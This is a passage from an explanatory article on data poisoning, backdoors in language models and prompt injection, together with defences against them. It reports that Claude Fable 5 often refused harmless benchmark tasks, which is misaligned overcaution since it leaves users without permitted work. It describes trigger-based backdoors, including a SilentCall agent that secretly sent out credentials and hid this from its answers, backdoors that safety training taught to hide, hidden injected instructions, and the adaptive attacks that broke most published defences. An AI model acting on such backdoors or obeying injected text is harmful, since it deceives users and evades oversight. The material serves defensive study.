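
Attackers can also poison the human ratings used to train a model. Developers use people's comparisons of answers to train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr poisoned these comparisons to create a backdoor that makes the language model comply with harmful requests when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. If a service trains its model on customers' ratings, any customer can try to influence the model.

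### A backdoor from 250 documents

Earlier research on poisoning pretraining, the first stage of training, described attacks as a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest models, that would mean an enormous number of documents. If an attack must poison a fixed percentage of the data, an attacker who controls a fixed number of web pages would become less dangerous as datasets grow.

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the developer Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250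 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random places. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. In an example Anthropic published, the ordinary text starts with a sentence about how plant cells absorb phosphate. A model with the backdoor should write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training.

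They measured it by perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They compared the models' output for 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger increased perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training.

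The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows how many documents of that length would make up 0.1% of the data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share formed by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
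| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

In the experiment, poisoning the largest model took the same number of documents as poisoning the smallest, even though the largest was trained on 22 times as much data. A larger dataset therefore does not weaken this attack, and it gives attackers more places to put their documents. Souly and colleagues also cite an estimate that the timed edits to Wikipedia could poison 0.27% of a typical pretraining dataset, about 1,700 times the share that 250 documents made up in the largest model's training data.

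The spam filter suggests one reason for this result, since ordinary emails had no effect on the weight of a phrase they never contained. A second set of experiments fits that explanation. The researchers taught a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more of them when the researchers packed many into the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each update. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour, as the filter needed about 60 steps.

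Fine-tuning gave similar results with a more harmful behaviour. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and its general abilities barely changed. The researchers found the same pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

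Larger models may also learn from fewer examples. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) tested poisoned fine-tuning data on 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and, according to Souly and colleagues, concluded that larger models are more susceptible.

The attack in the main result only makes a model produce gibberish, which is a nuisance, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that more complex behaviour, such as taking malicious actions in particular situations, may require more data. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and nobody can tell from these experiments whether 250 documents would still be enough for a model with 520 billion, 40 times as many.

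### False medical facts

Unlike a backdoor, a false belief about medicine needs no secret trigger, so any patient who asks about the subject may receive the wrong answer.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a public dataset that many developers have used. They replaced some of its text with AI-written medical articles containing false claims. According to the paper's supplement, 50,000 such articles cost less than $100. The researchers trained their own models with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters. The hospital system NYU Langone mistakenly says in a summary that they put misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2.

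Some of the models learned from data in which 0.5% or 1% of the tokens were false. The researchers then tried much smaller amounts of vaccine misinformation. They report, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, that replacing 1 million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, increased harmful content by 4.8%. The 2,000 articles this took cost $5 to generate. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, an account of the study, reports that over 7% of answers were harmful with that amount of poison and over 10% with ten times as much.

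The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard tests for medical language models, so a hospital that chose a model by its test scores would have had no warning that it was poisoned. The researchers' remedy was a program that compares a model's statements with a database of medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful content, but judging by its other published score, about one in five of the passages it flagged were harmless.

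They also estimated that poisoning LLaMA 2, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. They kept the poisoned share of the training data at 0.001%, whereas the backdoor experiments suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. Both findings may be right. A made-up trigger appears nowhere else in the data, but The Pile contains an average of more than 200,000 mentions of each of the 60 medical topics in the study. The share may still matter for false claims about vaccines because they have to compete with a great deal of accurate text.

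### False documents in a retrieval store

If a chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, an attacker can get it to repeat a false claim by adding a document to the collection it searches, without altering its training data.

Suppose a company's chatbot searches 100,000 files and gives the model the five passages that best match the question. An attacker adds a file with a passage that closely matches questions about refunds but states the wrong deadline. If that passage ranks among the top five, the model may repeat the false deadline, especially if none of the other four contradicts it. The model doesn't receive the rest of the files, so they don't affect its answer.

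This attack doesn't change the model's parameters, so it ends when someone deletes the file. It also works immediately, whereas poisoned training data has no effect until a developer collects it and trains a new model. Anyone who can add documents can carry out the attack, so a collection that only a few editors control is much safer than a shared folder. A chatbot that searches the web will read pages written by anyone. The false document might also contain hidden instructions to the model, but a false statement alone can be enough.

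### Whether later training removes the poison

Developers train a language model further after pretraining, so a backdoor reaches users only if it survives that training. The toy filter's backdoor would survive indefinitely, because ordinary emails never change the weight on the phrase, but backdoors in large networks can weaken. When Souly and colleagues continued training their German-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the trigger slowly became less effective.

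All the attacks worked almost perfectly at first, but how quickly they weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. One backdoor initially weakened faster than another but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The researchers had only three cases, so they drew no general rule. They did not test whether the backdoors from their main experiment would survive the training that makes a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

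Earlier experiments only partly answer this question. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that gibberish backdoors survived this kind of training, but their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less text than is usual for their size. Hubinger and colleagues found in the same year that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they had not inserted the backdoors during pretraining. Souly and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive.

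Gu and colleagues tested a simpler case in 2017. A customer downloads the backdoored American traffic-sign network, keeps its early layers, and retrains the last three on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of unaltered Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of those with the American trigger. A network built from a clean original classified 72.7% of unaltered signs and 70.2% of triggered signs correctly. If the attacker strengthened the units that responded to the trigger before publishing the network, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on unaltered ones. Because the customer retrained only the last three layers, the backdoor could survive more easily than if the whole network had been retrained.

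### Experiments and real attacks

All of these results come from researchers who poisoned their own copies of data or models. They showed that attackers could place material in public datasets, and that a small amount of material can change a model. But Souly and colleagues note that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, which would also have to survive realistic later training.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison two image datasets. In the smaller one, they found only one domain that had changed owners and now served different images, and its new owner was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they examined a few thousand domains with altered images, including the 700 with the most altered images, and none appeared malicious. They looked only for this method and stopped in 2022, so they could not have found poisoned text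 or timed edits.

A lack of known incidents is also weaker evidence about backdoors than about most attacks, because a good backdoor passes ordinary tests and may remain unused for years. Even when poisoned data causes harm, people may blame something else. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of the risks to health systems, warns that hospitals could mistake a weakness introduced in training for an attack on the deployed model.

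## Detecting and containing poisoned data and tampered models

A developer can check data before training, limit how much any one example influences the result, and search the finished model for a backdoor. A company that gets its model from someone else usually can't see the training data, so it has to rely on the supplier's claims and on tests of the model.

### Recording where data came from

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single pixel of a picture changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A digital signature also shows who approved the file. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.

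The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (May 2025) with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance advises developers to log the origin of their data in a signed database that allows additions but no alterations. Anyone who revises the data should sign the new version. If the database fails its check before a training run, the developer should stop and look for changes.

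Hashes can block the attack that uses expired web domains. The people who compile a list of image links publish each image's hash, and developers discard any download that doesn't match. This check also discards harmless images that a website has resized, and it doesn't detect images that were already malicious when first hashed.

The NSA suggests countering timed edits to Wikipedia by copying articles in a random order, or by freezing edits until volunteers have reviewed them. Reviewers would still find it difficult to recognise a malicious edit that looks valid to people and affects only what a model learns.

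Ordinary web pages are harder to protect because they change constantly and have no trusted original to compare with. The guidance suggests accepting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. It advises organisations not to use web data they can't check properly, but developers of large language models depend on such data.

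### Filtering out unusual examples

Filters look for examples that differ statistically from the rest. The poisoned documents in the 250-document study should be fairly easy to find, since each ended in several hundred random tokens. Fluent articles containing false medical claims look like ordinary text, and clean-label pictures have correct labels, so a filter for odd text or wrong labels would miss both.

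Other filters examine the internal values that a trained network computes for each training example. Examples that share a trigger may form a separate group, even if they look normal to people. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) points out that these filters need the poisoned training set. A company with only the finished model therefore can't use them.

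An imperfect filter makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. If a filter removes 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker who publishes 2,500 of them still gets 250 into the data. A stricter filter catches more poisoned documents but also removes more harmless text, especially unusual text such as writing in a rare language.

The NSA also recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. This is unlikely to help much against backdoors like those in the 250-document study, because their success did not depend on the amount of clean data.

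### Training many models and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a training method that provides a provable defense against data poisoning. It splits the training data into, say, 250 parts, using a hash of each example to choose its part, and trains a separate model on each. The models then vote on every new input.

Suppose 161 models label a picture "dog", 60 label it "cat" and 29 choose other classes. An attacker who inserts or removes one training example changes only one model's training data, and therefore at most one vote. In the worst case, a vote moves from "dog" to "cat" and the lead shrinks by two. After 50 such changes, "dog" still wins by 111 votes to 110, but a 51st could reverse the result.

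The proof holds whatever the inserted examples contain. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so the guarantee covers 25 altered examples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that such methods also protect against backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool the models without poisoning.

The method greatly reduces accuracy, because each model learns from very little data. Levine and Feizi tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures. The last column shows how many examples could be inserted or removed with half of the test pictures still certain to receive the correct label.

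| Parts | Pictures per part | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none, as fewer than half were correct |

An ordinary network classifies about 95% of these pictures correctly. Using more parts raises the largest possible guarantee, which is half the number of parts, but makes the models worse and their votes more divided. A lead of 161 to 60 is therefore much larger than this method usually achieved on CIFAR-10. The method did better on handwritten digits, where it reached 95.9% accuracy and tolerated 448 changes using 1,200 parts.

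Training all 250 CIFAR-10 models took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. The computation needed to use them may matter more, because every answer requires running all 250.

A later version, in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), strengthens the guarantees by training several models on each example. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, both versions are within a constant factor of the best possible protection, as long as the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

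The method does not suit training a large language model. The 13-billion-parameter model in the 250-document study was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens into 250 parts would give each model about 1 billion, enough for only 52 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The developer would have 250 weak models instead of one strong one. Training 250 strong models would take 250 times as much text and computation.

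Voting is also difficult because two good answers to a question rarely use the same words. The models could vote on one token at a time, but an attacker who changed a single close vote could alter the rest of the answer. Even then, 250 parts could not guarantee protection against more than 125 inserted documents.

### Opening a model from someone else

Many companies download a model instead of training one, and the file can be dangerous. Python's pickle format, which developers have long used to save models, can store instructions as well as numbers, so loading a pickle file can run an attacker's program. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported finding two models on Hugging Face that did this, neither of which the site's scanner had flagged as unsafe. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so loading them does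 not run code from the file.

A safe file format does not remove a backdoor in the model's weights. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, an experiment by Pallakonda and colleagues with AI agents that could use software tools. The agents behaved normally until the computer's date reached a chosen year. After that, in at least 99.6% of cases, they sent login credentials to the attacker alongside their legitimate work and did not mention it in their answers. Monitoring the agents' use of tools revealed the behaviour, which standard alignment tests did not detect.

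A publisher can sign a model so that customers can detect any later change to the file. The signature would still be valid if the publisher had planted a backdoor or unknowingly trained on poisoned data. The NSA therefore advises customers to ask for a formal statement that the training data contained no known compromised material. An honest publisher can still be wrong, because the statement covers only poisoned data that someone has already found.

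### Searching for the trigger

A company that doesn't trust such a statement can search the model for a trigger. It can't try every phrase, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ sequences of just three tokens.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced research towards a practical scanner. The scanner tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples that it has memorised, then looks for recurring text that could be a trigger. It tests each candidate by its effects on the model's output and on its attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens. It works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

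According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still flag none of the 13 about a quarter of the time.

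The scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, and it can't find a poisoned example that the model has not memorised. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation in their own backdoored model. The scanner also needs the model's parameters, so customers can't scan a model they reach only through a supplier's website. It doesn't repair models, and AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* explains that the main option after a positive result is to discard the model.

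Finding one trigger may not be enough to block a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can also set off the harmful behaviour. Some backdoors respond to a writing style or a grammatical pattern, so an unlimited number of inputs can trigger them. To block all of these inputs, the defender has to work out the rule that determines which ones activate the backdoor.

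*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that this is possible for a large class of backdoors. Suppose an attacker used 500 examples, labelled according to a secret rule, to teach a model when to misbehave. A defender who has 500 similar examples, and knows which ones trigger the backdoor, can repeat the attacker's training to get a model that follows nearly the same rule. If the rule were too complicated to learn from those examples, the attacker's own training would have failed too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported this result.

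The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which usually come from deliberate testing or investigating an attack. It therefore doesn't show how to discover that a model has a backdoor. It also doesn't cover attackers who write the rule directly into the parameters or optimise the poisoned inputs.

### Inspecting a model's internal values

A defender who has no trigger examples can look for unusual activity inside the model. One method is to train a linear classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal values. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, in controlled experiments, probes recognised with an AUROC above 99% when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen normal one.

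A probe with such a score can still raise many false alarms, because triggers are rare. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger and the probe wrongly flags 1% of normal prompts, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. A backdoor trained to evade a known probe might also escape it.

Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect model with a public one that they assume is clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal values on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The two models should then differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or resemble it.

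The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference. They scored the top ten on a scale where 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first. With one version of the method, the rankings for eight backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.74, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. An auditor also has to read the top groups and judge whether they reveal a backdoor, because the method produces a top ten whether or not the model has one.

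They also tried to defeat their own method by training a backdoored model to keep its internal values close to the clean model's. This training hid the backdoor only when it also weakened the backdoor. That result is encouraging, but many defences against perturbed images survived their designers' attacks and failed against later ones.

### Retraining and pruning

In the toy spam filter, the developer could easily remove a backdoor by finding the large weight on a phrase that no ordinary email contains and setting it to zero. Pruning applies the same idea to a large network by removing the units that respond to the trigger, but this may also make the network less accurate on ordinary inputs.

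Finding which parts of a model to remove is also difficult. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used a second network to separate a language model's internal values into features, some of which identified prompts containing the backdoor's trigger almost perfectly. Yet removing many of the features that best identified these prompts rarely stopped the backdoor from working. Removing features from the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, could suppress it.

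Further training is the other option, but backdoors can survive ordinary safety training. Hubinger and colleagues found that training a model on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour could even teach it to hide its trigger better. The *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, but only in the models tested. This method perturbs a model's internal values during training to provoke the unwanted behaviour, then corrects it.

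### Backdoors that no test can find

Under widely accepted cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give a model a backdoor that no practical test will reveal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model to approve loans. The company could secretly sell applicants instructions for making a tiny change to their details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

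Their first construction works with any classifier and uses digital signatures. The trainer adds a component that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component reverses the original classifier's decision; otherwise the decision stands. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so the bank could test billions of applications without finding one on which the two classifiers differ.

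This backdoor is black-box undetectable, meaning nobody can find it in a reasonable time by sending inputs and reading outputs. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An expert who examined the code might still notice a component that checks signatures.

White-box undetectability is much stronger. Even someone who has all the parameters and the training data cannot tell in a reasonable time whether the model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for a simple kind of network that computes

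h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))).

The numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are drawn at random before training, which sets only the weights wᵢ. A cosine changes sign when the expression in its inner brackets moves by one half. The dishonest trainer chooses a secret key k and draws the random numbers so that each gᵢ·k is close to one half, plus or minus a whole number. Adding k to any application then reverses the sign of every term. If the terms were 0.9, −0.4 and 0.2, their sum changes from 0.7 to −0.7, which reverses the decision.

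These numbers look like ordinary random numbers to anyone without the key. Telling the two apart would be at least as hard as finding very short vectors in a high-dimensional lattice, a regular grid of points. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of such problems to design encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

The trainer can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. A bank that demanded proof of correct training would therefore also have to supply those numbers or verify where they came from. With this method, though, anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and learn the key, a weakness the signature method doesn't have.

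These impossibility results are the strongest support so far for the Japanese ministries' "cannot", but the white-box proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer of random values. Developers of modern language models train every layer, and the researchers leave open whether such a backdoor would survive that. They did prove that a trainer can rebuild any network, at a similar size, so that the usual gradient-based training no longer changes it, which means a customer could not remove a backdoor by fine-tuning it that way.

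### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might be able to remove even an undetectable backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands without checking for germs first.

Suppose the correct outputs follow the formula y = 3 + 7x, and a model returns them for every input except x = 5, where an attacker has made it return 100. To find the correct output for 5, the defender queries the model on two random inputs, say 1 and 3, and gets 10 and 24. A straight line through those points gives the correct value, 38, at x = 5. The defender repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median, in case some pairs include a corrupted output. An attacker could defeat this only by corrupting a large share of the outputs, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal.

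The defender doesn't need to see the model's parameters, but must know that the correct answers are close to a linear function of the inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also have methods for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as small decision trees. These methods can magnify the model's errors considerably. With 100 input values, the basic method for linear functions guarantees an answer accurate to within 1 only if most of the model's answers are accurate to within 0.0005.

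They also proved that no such method can work efficiently for every kind of data. If the correct answers have no pattern, like the numbers in a telephone directory, the answers to other questions do not help with the one the attacker has changed. The defender then has to collect about as much trustworthy data as training a new model would take. Photographs and language have patterns, but nobody has shown that those patterns are simple enough for this approach.

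Randomised smoothing, the noise-based defence against perturbed pictures, needs no such formula and can cancel a backdoor triggered by a very small change to the input. But a trainer who knows how much noise the defender will add can design the backdoor to require a larger change, or make the model wrong on every input near a chosen one.

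## Instructions hidden in the text a language model reads

A language model with clean training data and no backdoor can still do what an attacker wants because of something it reads. In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that makes the model act against its operator's instructions. The attacker can type this text into the chat (direct injection) or put it in a web page, email or file that the model reads later (indirect injection).

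The communications ministry describes direct injections in which the attacker tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions, asks it to play a role, writes the request in unusual characters, or disguises it as another task, such as a grammar exercise on the hidden system prompt. Someone who types a direct injection is using the service, so the provider may be able to ban them. With an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim, and the attacker may never have used the service.

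### From a web page to a false answer

In the ministry's fact-checking example, a sentence hidden in a web page makes a chatbot confirm a false story. When a user asks about the story, the orchestrator fetches the page and builds the model's input.

Suppose the operator's system prompt has 300 tokens, the question has 20, and the page has 2,000, including the attacker's 25-token sentence. The model receives a single list of 2,320 tokens and uses the whole list to compute the probability of each possible next token. The attacker's 25 tokens enter this calculation in the same way as the operator's 300. Because developers have trained the model to follow instructions, the hidden sentence makes "This story is true" a more likely answer.

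The answer contains no secrets or banned words, so a guardrail that checks for those lets it through. The user has no sign that the page's author dictated it. The attacker edited their own page, and the orchestrator had permission to fetch it, so no break-in was needed.

If the model can use tools, an attacker can use the hidden sentence to request an action instead of a false answer. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) cite real incidents in which injections let attackers steal data or run code on someone else's system.

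### Why the database remedy does not carry over

SQL injection has a reliable remedy, the parameterised query, which separates the database command from the visitor's text. The website first sends the database a command with a blank in it, such as "find the orders of the customer named ___". The database interprets this command before it receives the visitor's text, which it can use only to fill the blank. If the visitor types a command to delete every order, the database looks for a customer with that name and finds none. The remedy works for any text, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

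In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned security professionals not to expect a remedy for language models like the one for SQL injection. He explains that a language model only predicts the next token, so any text inserted into a prompt joins the same sequence as the instructions. Labels around that text are also tokens, and the model has only learned from examples how much weight to give them.

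He concludes that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection as completely as they can stop SQL injection. He prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker tricks a program into doing something the attacker lacks the authority to do. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore limit the damage that a confused model can do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

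SQL injection became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software. He gives a structural reason to expect language models' weakness to last, but says only that there is "a good chance" it will. His argument concerns current models and doesn't rule out a future model with a separate channel for data.

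### Defences inside the model and around it

A developer can train a model to rank instructions by their source. An annex to the communications ministry's guidelines describes giving the system prompt priority over the user's messages and outside material. The developer trains the model on cases where these sources conflict and rewards answers that follow the higher-ranked one. For example, if an email contains an order to reveal a customer's password, the rewarded answer summarises the email and ignores the order. This makes the right response more likely, but an attacker may find wording that the examples did not prepare the model for.

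A provider can also use the system prompt to list forbidden operations and explain how to handle doubtful requests. The model processes these rules as more tokens, so they influence its answer but don't enforce anything. The ministry also advises providers to keep passwords and access keys out of the system prompt, so that the prompt contains no secrets for the model to reveal if it fails to follow the rules.

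A third option is for the provider to put tags around untrusted text and tell the model to use that text only as reference. The tags can include a trust level, such as high for an official government announcement and low for an anonymous message board. Some providers also repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, to keep the model on the original task.

Guardrails can check retrieved material as well as prompts and answers. The simplest kind compares text with a list of forbidden phrases, such as a command that deletes a database table. It is fast and predictable, but attackers can reword a request in more ways than a list can cover. Another kind uses a second language model to judge the text. It can recognise new wording, but it slows the service and sometimes makes mistakes, and attackers can try to manipulate it too. The ministry recommends using both.

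Ordinary software can check some outputs exactly. If a chatbot can issue refunds, a program can require the amount to be a number between 0 and 50 before the payment system receives it. An injection might still cause a wrong refund of 50, but it can't cause one of 5,000, however it is worded.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports tests of twelve published defences. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, often from tests that used a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which they improved after each failure. Some of their methods used a language model to suggest new wording, and they also ran a contest with more than 500 people.

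The table gives the success rates of the strongest automated attacks the researchers reported. Some of the defences target prompt injection, and others target jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own safety rules.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | above 95% |
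| RPO | Adds optimised wording to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known injections | all cases tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | all cases tested |
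| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

How well a defence appeared to work depended heavily on the attack used to test it. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Detectors had trouble because many successful injections looked like ordinary office notes, so blocking them would also have blocked harmless text.

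On a selected group of tasks and defences, the automated search found a successful attack in 69% of cases, while at least one human participant did so in every case.

These rates are for a determined attacker with plenty of computing power. In the tests on detectors, the attacker also saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which many real attackers would not. The researchers were testing whether anyone could break each defence and did not try to measure the effort required. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. The rates come from different benchmarks, so they don't show which defence is best.

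Nasr and colleagues conclude that designers should try hard to break their own defences, as researchers had already learned from perturbed images. A low success rate on a fixed list of attacks shows little, because the designers may have built the defence around similar examples. The team also wants designers to make their defences easy for others to attack, since human attackers did so well in their contest. The team checked every successful attack by hand, because attacks can also fool the models that researchers often use to score such tests.

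### Injection rates in 2026

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent divides the work among several others. They paired each of 97 ordinary tasks with every attacker goal in the same setting, for a total of 949 cases, and counted one result per case. The table shows the results without added defences. Its last column shows how often each model completed the ordinary tasks when there was no attack.

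| Model | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% |

The two most recent models resisted these attacks far better than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a model can also have a low attack success rate for other reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed at most of its ordinary tasks, so it would probably fail at many of the attacker's tasks too. Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless requests, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

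Zero successes in 949 cases are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4% on attacks of this kind. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the result for GPT-5.5 may reflect the benchmark's choice of attacks, and they cite a large study in which adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model tested. The jump from 1% to over 95% in the earlier study shows how much the choice of attacks can matter. A provider should not read 0.0% as the chance that a determined attacker will succeed, particularly one who can try many times.

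### A plan that untrusted text cannot change

A designer can assume that a model will follow malicious instructions and build the system so that they have little effect, rather than train the model to ignore them. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, does this by dividing the work between two language models. It builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison.

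Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. A planning model receives only this request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, sends the entries to a second model for formatting, and emails the result to the boss's address. Ordinary software then runs the program. The planning model never receives the calendar entries, and the second model, which does, cannot use any tools.

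If an outsider sends a calendar invitation containing an order to forward all the user's emails, the second model may try to follow the order, but it can only return text. The program has no step that forwards emails, and nothing in the calendar can add one. This property is called control-flow integrity, and it holds however persuasive the injected text is.

CaMeL also records where each value in the program came from and who may read it, and anything computed from that value inherits the record. If the program tries to send a summary of salary data to someone who isn't allowed to see the salaries, CaMeL blocks the message. A provider has to write the rules for these checks, and a rule that is too loose will let some leaks through.

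Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe other ways to restrict an agent. In one example, a customer-service agent can only choose from a fixed list of replies and never reads the results. In another, an agent looks for invoices by giving each file to a separate model, which can answer only yes or no. A malicious file can still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect how the other files are handled.

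*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent read untrusted text but requires it to act by writing code in a restricted programming language. Before the code runs, a compiler rejects any program that could send classified data somewhere without permission. Instructions hidden in that text can change what the agent writes, but the code still has to pass this check. The guarantee depends on the compiler and the surrounding software being correct.

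### What can still go wrong

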